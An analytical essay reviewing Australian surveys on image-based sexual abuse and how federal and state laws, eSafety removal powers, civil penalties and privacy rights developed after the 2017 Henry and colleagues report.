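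A similar claim followed the three-country survey by Powell, Scott and colleagues. *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* (2020), a news release, reported that one in three Australians had been victims of such abuse, up from one in five in 2016, and that one in six admitted committing it, up from one in ten. This time the researchers compared the same three behaviours. The newer sample also included people up to 64, which should have lowered the rate. The increase is therefore harder to dismiss than the supposed doubling of 2017.

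In the next large survey, in mid-2023, Umbach and colleagues found that a smaller share of Australian respondents (24.5%) had experienced image-based abuse, even though they counted five behaviours, adding stolen and altered images to the usual three. Part of the drop comes from age, because their sample had no upper age limit and older people reported less abuse. They also asked only about events since the age of 18. The panel, questions and ages all changed between surveys, so the figures of 23%, 35% and 24.5% do not show a trend.

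| Data collected | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,956 Australians aged 18 to 54, opt-in panel | Distribution of a nude or semi-nude image | 10% |
| 2016 | 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49, opt-in panel | Taking, distribution or threats since age 16 | 22.7% |
| 2017, eSafety | 4,122 Australians aged 15 and over, probability and opt-in panels | Distribution only (rate for adults) | 11% |
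| 2019, three countries | More than 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 64 | Taking, distribution or threats | 35.2% |
| 2021, Child Maltreatment Study | Representative Australian sample | Sharing of a sexual image before age 18 | 7.6% |
| 2023, Umbach and colleagues | At least 1,600 Australians aged 18 and over, YouGov panel | Taking, altering, stealing, distribution or threats since age 18 | 24.5% |

The best evidence for a real increase is the rate of distribution among all adults, which eSafety put at 11% in 2017 and Umbach and colleagues put at 15.9% in 2023. Umbach and colleagues suggest that abuse may have grown and that people spent more time online during the pandemic, but they advise caution because the methods differed. YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too quickly, and staff read the open-text answers. That is more checking than Henry and colleagues describe for 2016,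 but Mercer notes that standard speed checks miss most bogus respondents.

The 2023 survey supports the broad scale of the original result. Umbach and colleagues used a different panel company and weighted the answers to match the Census, and they also found that between a fifth and a quarter of Australian respondents reported some form of abuse. Australia's rate was close to that of the United States (24.2%), below Mexico's (29.8%) and well above Poland's (13.6%). Because all the respondents came from online panels, the agreement could reflect errors that such panels share. A large survey covering taking, distribution and threats, with participants recruited only by random selection, would remove much of the doubt.

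## What did the authors recommend, and did the survey change Australian law?

In May 2017 only Victoria and South Australia had made it an offence to distribute an intimate image without consent or threaten to do so. Elsewhere police had to rely on broader laws, such as those on stalking, blackmail or voyeurism. The main federal option was the offence of using a "carriage service", such as a phone or internet connection, in a way that reasonable people would find menacing, harassing or offensive. Prosecutors had used it against two cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy after one of them had sex with a female cadet and secretly streamed it to men in another room. Both received good behaviour bonds. Many of the legal and police experts Henry and colleagues interviewed said that few people knew about this offence and that police seldom used it for intimate images.

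The federal government had promised only civil penalties, fines a court can impose without a criminal conviction. In their 2017 summary, Henry and colleagues asked for much more: a specific federal offence and consistent state laws, a right to sue for invasion of privacy, a helpline and a single place to report abuse, stronger action by online platforms, laws and services that covered threats, and public education. Governments have since acted on nearly all of these recommendations, though many of the reforms had begun before the survey came out.

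### A federal offence and consistent state laws

The government at first saw no need for a new federal offence. In its discussion paper *Civil penalties regime for non-consensual sharing of intimate images* (2017), the Department of Communications and the Arts counted 884 proven charges against 432 defendants under the carriage-service law. Only some of those cases involved intimate images. Mitch Fifield (2017), the communications minister, argued that victims often avoid criminal charges because court cases are slow and expensive, and that women wanted the images removed quickly.

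Labor, then in opposition, argued in Michelle Rowland's *Legislation to criminalise image based abuse passes Senate* (2018) that civil penalties alone understated the seriousness of the abuse. All 52 stakeholders whom Henry and colleagues interviewed for their full report also wanted specific offences. They thought a dedicated law would make clear to the public that the behaviour was wrong and give police more confidence to act. Several added that it would achieve little without training and publicity. Neither side had much evidence on deterrence, because there was hardly any research on how such laws had worked anywhere.

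In February 2018, the Senate added criminal offences to the government's civil penalties bill. In *Second Reading Speech*, Paul Fletcher (2018) told the House of Representatives that these amendments had technical faults and that the government would replace them with its own offences. Rowland (2018) welcomed the "change of heart". The House passed the bill on 16 August, and Mitch Fifield (2018) now praised its "civil and criminal penalties".

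The new law was the *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018*. It made the existing carriage-service offence more serious when the material was private and sexual, with a maximum of five years in prison. Because it built on that offence, prosecutors still had to prove that the conduct was menacing, harassing or offensive. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 removed that requirement. Since September 2024 it has been a federal crime to transmit sexual material showing an adult without that person's consent, whether the material is real or altered, with a maximum of six years in prison. This is much closer to what Henry and colleagues asked for in 2017.

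New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory passed offences in 2017. The NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Bill 2017* covered recording, distribution and threats, each punishable by up to three years in prison. It also let a court order an offender to delete the images, with up to two years in prison for refusing. The Northern Territory followed in 2018, and Queensland and Western Australia in 2019. Tasmania relied on older offences of recording people in breach of their privacy and publishing the recordings.

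Interviewees described a weakness in Victoria's law. Its offences, like South Australia's, were summary offences, the less serious kind that magistrates hear. One interviewee said this stopped police from arresting a suspect for interview and seizing his phone, so they tended to look for a more serious charge such as stalking. Victoria fixed this in 2023 by moving the offences into its main criminal statute and raising the maximum penalty to three years in prison.

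The laws are more consistent than they were in 2017, but they still differ on threats and the taking of images. New South Wales and the ACT made threats a crime even if the image does not exist, as the interviewees had wanted. The 2024 federal offence covers only transmission, so police must use state law or the older carriage-service offence against threats.

Federal law is weakest on taking images without consent, the most common form of abuse in the survey. Flynn and Henry (2017), in *More than "Revenge Pornography"*, quote a police officer on a man who hid cameras around a shared house to film his three female flatmates undressing. If he never sent the footage to anyone or threatened to, the federal offence would not apply. The federal parliament's powers cover communications services, so this kind of case is mostly left to the states.

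### Removal notices and civil penalties

The 2018 Act also gave eSafety new powers. The Parliament of Australia's *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Bill 2018* (2018) prohibits posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to post one, on social media, messaging services or websites. If a victim, or someone acting for them, makes a sound complaint to eSafety, the Commissioner can send a removal notice to the person who posted the image, the platform or the company hosting the website. Recipients originally had 48 hours to take the image down, but the Online Safety Act 2021 cut this to 24. A company that ignores the notice breaks the law even if it had nothing to do with the original post.

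To obtain a civil penalty, the Commissioner takes the person or company to the Federal Court. She has to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, which is easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The money goes to the government, and the person who pays does not receive a criminal conviction. In 2018 the maximum penalty was $105,000 for an individual and $525,000 for a company. The Commissioner can also give a formal warning, issue an infringement notice or seek an injunction.

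In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay $343,500 for posting deepfake images of Australian women. The penalty was far larger than the fines from the first New South Wales prosecutions, but it came seven years after the scheme began.

One industry representative told Henry and colleagues that the owner of a foreign "revenge porn" site was unlikely to care what Australian police said. The Department of Communications and the Arts also accepted that some images would stay online regardless of the law. Isabel, a youth representative, replied that authorities still try to remove child abuse material, which is just as hard to take down. In the Office of the eSafety Commissioner's *Image-Based Abuse Qualitative Research Summary* (2017), the few victims who had contacted websites themselves said Australian ones were the most responsive. One woman thought it had taken a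 couple of years to get her pictures off a photo-sharing site.

eSafety has had some success abroad. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company that ran "nudify" services, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. By November the company had blocked Australian users. eSafety acted under industry rules against child sexual exploitation material, however, so the case doesn't show that it could do the same for adults. People can also get around a national block with a virtual private network, which hides the user's location.

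### A right to sue for invasion of privacy

Before 2025, a victim who wanted compensation usually had to sue for breach of confidence. In 2008 a Victorian court awarded $40,000 to a woman whose former partner had shown other people a video of the couple having sex. In 2015 a Western Australian court awarded almost $50,000 to a woman whose ex-partner had posted explicit pictures of her on Facebook. But these were only two cases, and courts in other states might not have followed them.

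The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 created the general right to sue that Henry and colleagues wanted, and it took effect on 10 June 2025. A person can now sue over a serious invasion of privacy that was intentional or reckless, without proving financial loss. The Australian Law Reform Commission had already published a detailed proposal for such a right in 2014. The new right doesn't solve the problem that interviewees raised most often about civil law, which is that most victims can't afford to go to court.

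### Help for victims, platforms and education

Henry and colleagues wanted Australia to copy the United Kingdom's Revenge Porn Helpline, which had offered free legal advice since 2015. The existing Australian counselling line, 1800RESPECT, dealt with sexual assault and domestic violence, and the researchers thought some victims of image-based abuse would assume it was not for them. They also supported a single place to report abuse, which eSafety was already building.

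eSafety opened its online portal as a pilot in October 2017. The portal told victims how to collect evidence, how to ask someone to delete an image and which laws applied, and eSafety staff contacted websites on their behalf. eSafety had received about 400 complaints in the year before it opened. The portal met the request for a single reporting point more fully than the request for a telephone service with its own legal advisers.

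Facebook began a trial with eSafety in November 2017. People who feared that someone would share a picture of them could send it to Facebook through a secure link. An employee would look at it and create a "hash", a digital fingerprint of the file, and Facebook would delete the picture and block matching uploads. The block worked only on Facebook's own services. Victims also needed a copy of the image, so the trial could do little for someone who had been secretly filmed.

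Progress on education is harder to judge. eSafety had launched a website for women in March 2016 and begun training frontline workers that July, so this work also predates the survey. Victims interviewed for eSafety said they found plenty of advice online about preventing the abuse but very little about what to do afterwards, a problem the portal addressed. Henry and colleagues also wanted campaigns against victim-blaming, but nobody has repeated their attitude questions in a way that would show whether such campaigns worked.

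### Disagreements about what the law should cover

All but three of the 52 stakeholders wanted the law to cover altered images. Two of the three thought altered images did less harm. Cameron, an industry representative, called putting someone's head on another person's naked body "stupid and rude", and Louise, a victim support advocate, compared it to breach of copyright because nobody had abused a position of trust to get the picture. The third suggested defamation law. Most of the others said that people who see a convincing fake will react as if it were real, so the victim suffers in much the same way. That argument has become stronger as AI has improved. New South Wales and the ACT included altered images in their laws in 2017, and federal law now does too.

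Interviewees were more divided on whether prosecutors should have to prove an intention to cause harm. Some police and lawyers said they should, and Eleanor, a youth representative, worried about teenagers who did not understand what they were doing. Most interviewees disagreed, because people also share images to show off, to make money or out of boredom. They preferred that courts consider intention at sentencing. The Australian laws do not require prosecutors to prove an intention to cause harm, and New South Wales addressed the concern about teenagers by requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions to approve any charge against a child under 16.

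A minority thought that showing a picture to one friend should not count as distribution. Some supporters of a broad definition admitted that police would struggle to prove it. Bianca, a legal expert, still wanted the law to cover it, because the main aim was to change how people behave.

Parliament went further on religious dress than the interviewees. Most of them opposed extending the law to images such as one of a Muslim woman without her hijab, at least at that stage, but the 2018 federal scheme covered images of people without clothing of religious or cultural significance that they would normally wear in public.

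### Have police enforced the laws?

Victoria's crime statistics agency gave Henry and colleagues figures for 1 January 2015 to 18 July 2017.

| Offence in Victoria | Recorded cases | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing an intimate image | 415 | 62 |
| Threatening to distribute one | 144 | 52 |
| Using a device to observe someone's genital or anal region | 53 | 28 |

Police made an arrest in about 15% of distribution cases and 36% of threat cases. A victim can probably identify the person making a threat more easily than the person behind an anonymous post.

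Henry and colleagues contrasted these low numbers with the "1 in 5" result and suggested that the Victorian law was partly ineffective. The comparison is weak because their survey included abuse from many years earlier and the taking of images, while the police figures cover two and a half years and particular offences. Arrests also leave out people whom police cautioned or summonsed, and police mostly cautioned offenders under 18.

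The interviews are better evidence of a problem. Some victims went to a police station and were told that nothing could be done or that they should change their phone number. One support worker, Denise, gave her clients a printed copy of the law to take with them. Police also faced real difficulties, since a post from someone's account does not prove who wrote it, and technology companies could be slow or expensive to deal with.

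Enforcement started faster in New South Wales. Within about three months of the new law, police had charged 22 people, and courts had convicted three of them. One received a $3,750 fine, another a nine-month suspended sentence, and the third a good behaviour bond and a $1,000 fine. Victoria averaged about 11 arrests for distribution and threats every three months. The comparison is rough because the New South Wales figure counts charges rather than arrests and includes recording offences, but it fits the interviewees' view that police do more when they have stronger powers.

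### Did the survey influence the reforms?

The survey gave politicians numbers to quote, and its authors helped eSafety plan its services. I see little sign that it caused Parliament to legislate.

Most of the reforms began too early for the survey to have prompted them. Two Labor MPs introduced a bill to create federal offences in October 2015. In February 2016 a Senate committee recommended making it an offence to record or share intimate images without consent, or to threaten to do so. It also asked the government to consider giving an agency the power to order images removed. The government funded the portal with $4.8 million in October 2016, announced its consultation on civil penalties in November, and agreed with the states in December to draft principles for consistent criminal laws. The *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Amendment Bill 2017*, which extended the Commissioner's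 role beyond children, dates from February 2017. Ministers published the national principles on 20 May 2017, the same month as the survey, so the survey can't have shaped them much.

The NSW Parliament described its bill as part of the response to a March 2016 committee report. Henry, Powell and Flynn had made a submission to that inquiry, so their earlier work may have had an effect. Henry and colleagues name another cause, the case of the patient whom a nurse photographed under anaesthetic. The patient had campaigned for a change in the law under the name Brieana Rose.

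It is more plausible that the survey influenced the law in the ACT. The ACT legislation register's *Crimes (Intimate Image Abuse) Amendment Bill 2017* (2017) records that Jeremy Hanson presented his private member's bill on 7 June 2017, weeks after the survey. But the national principles had also just come out, and New South Wales was already preparing its own law.

Politicians cited the survey in the federal debate of August 2018. Fletcher, the minister presenting the bill, told the House that intimate images of one in five Australians, and of one in two who were Indigenous or had a disability, had been shared without consent. This was wrong, because those figures also include people whose images were only taken without consent or who were only threatened with having them shared. The overall rate for distribution alone was 11%, about half the rate he gave.

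In *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images)*, the Labor MP Susan Templeman (2018) reported the three behaviours separately and correctly but gave the wrong age range. She also used the finding that four in five respondents wanted sharing to be a crime, which supported a position Labor had already held since 2015. The government still resisted making it a crime for more than a year after the survey appeared.

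The evidence of a link with eSafety is much stronger. The government had already decided to build the portal when eSafety commissioned research to prepare for it. The authors worked on two of the three parts of that research: the national survey and a study of websites where people trade images. The third part consisted of 38 interviews with victims and frontline workers and an online discussion among ten more victims. eSafety said that the research informed the portal's structure and the kinds of advice it offered.

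The eSafety Commissioner also cited *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* in October 2017 when explaining why the office used the term "image-based abuse". But the office was already using the term by May 2017, according to a discussion paper from the Department of Communications and the Arts. Powell had used the similar "image-based sexual abuse" in a newspaper in 2015, so the authors' earlier work may have influenced the choice more than the survey did. Most of the people interviewed for eSafety did not know the term. Many agreed that it described the abuse better than "revenge porn", although they thought it sounded academic.
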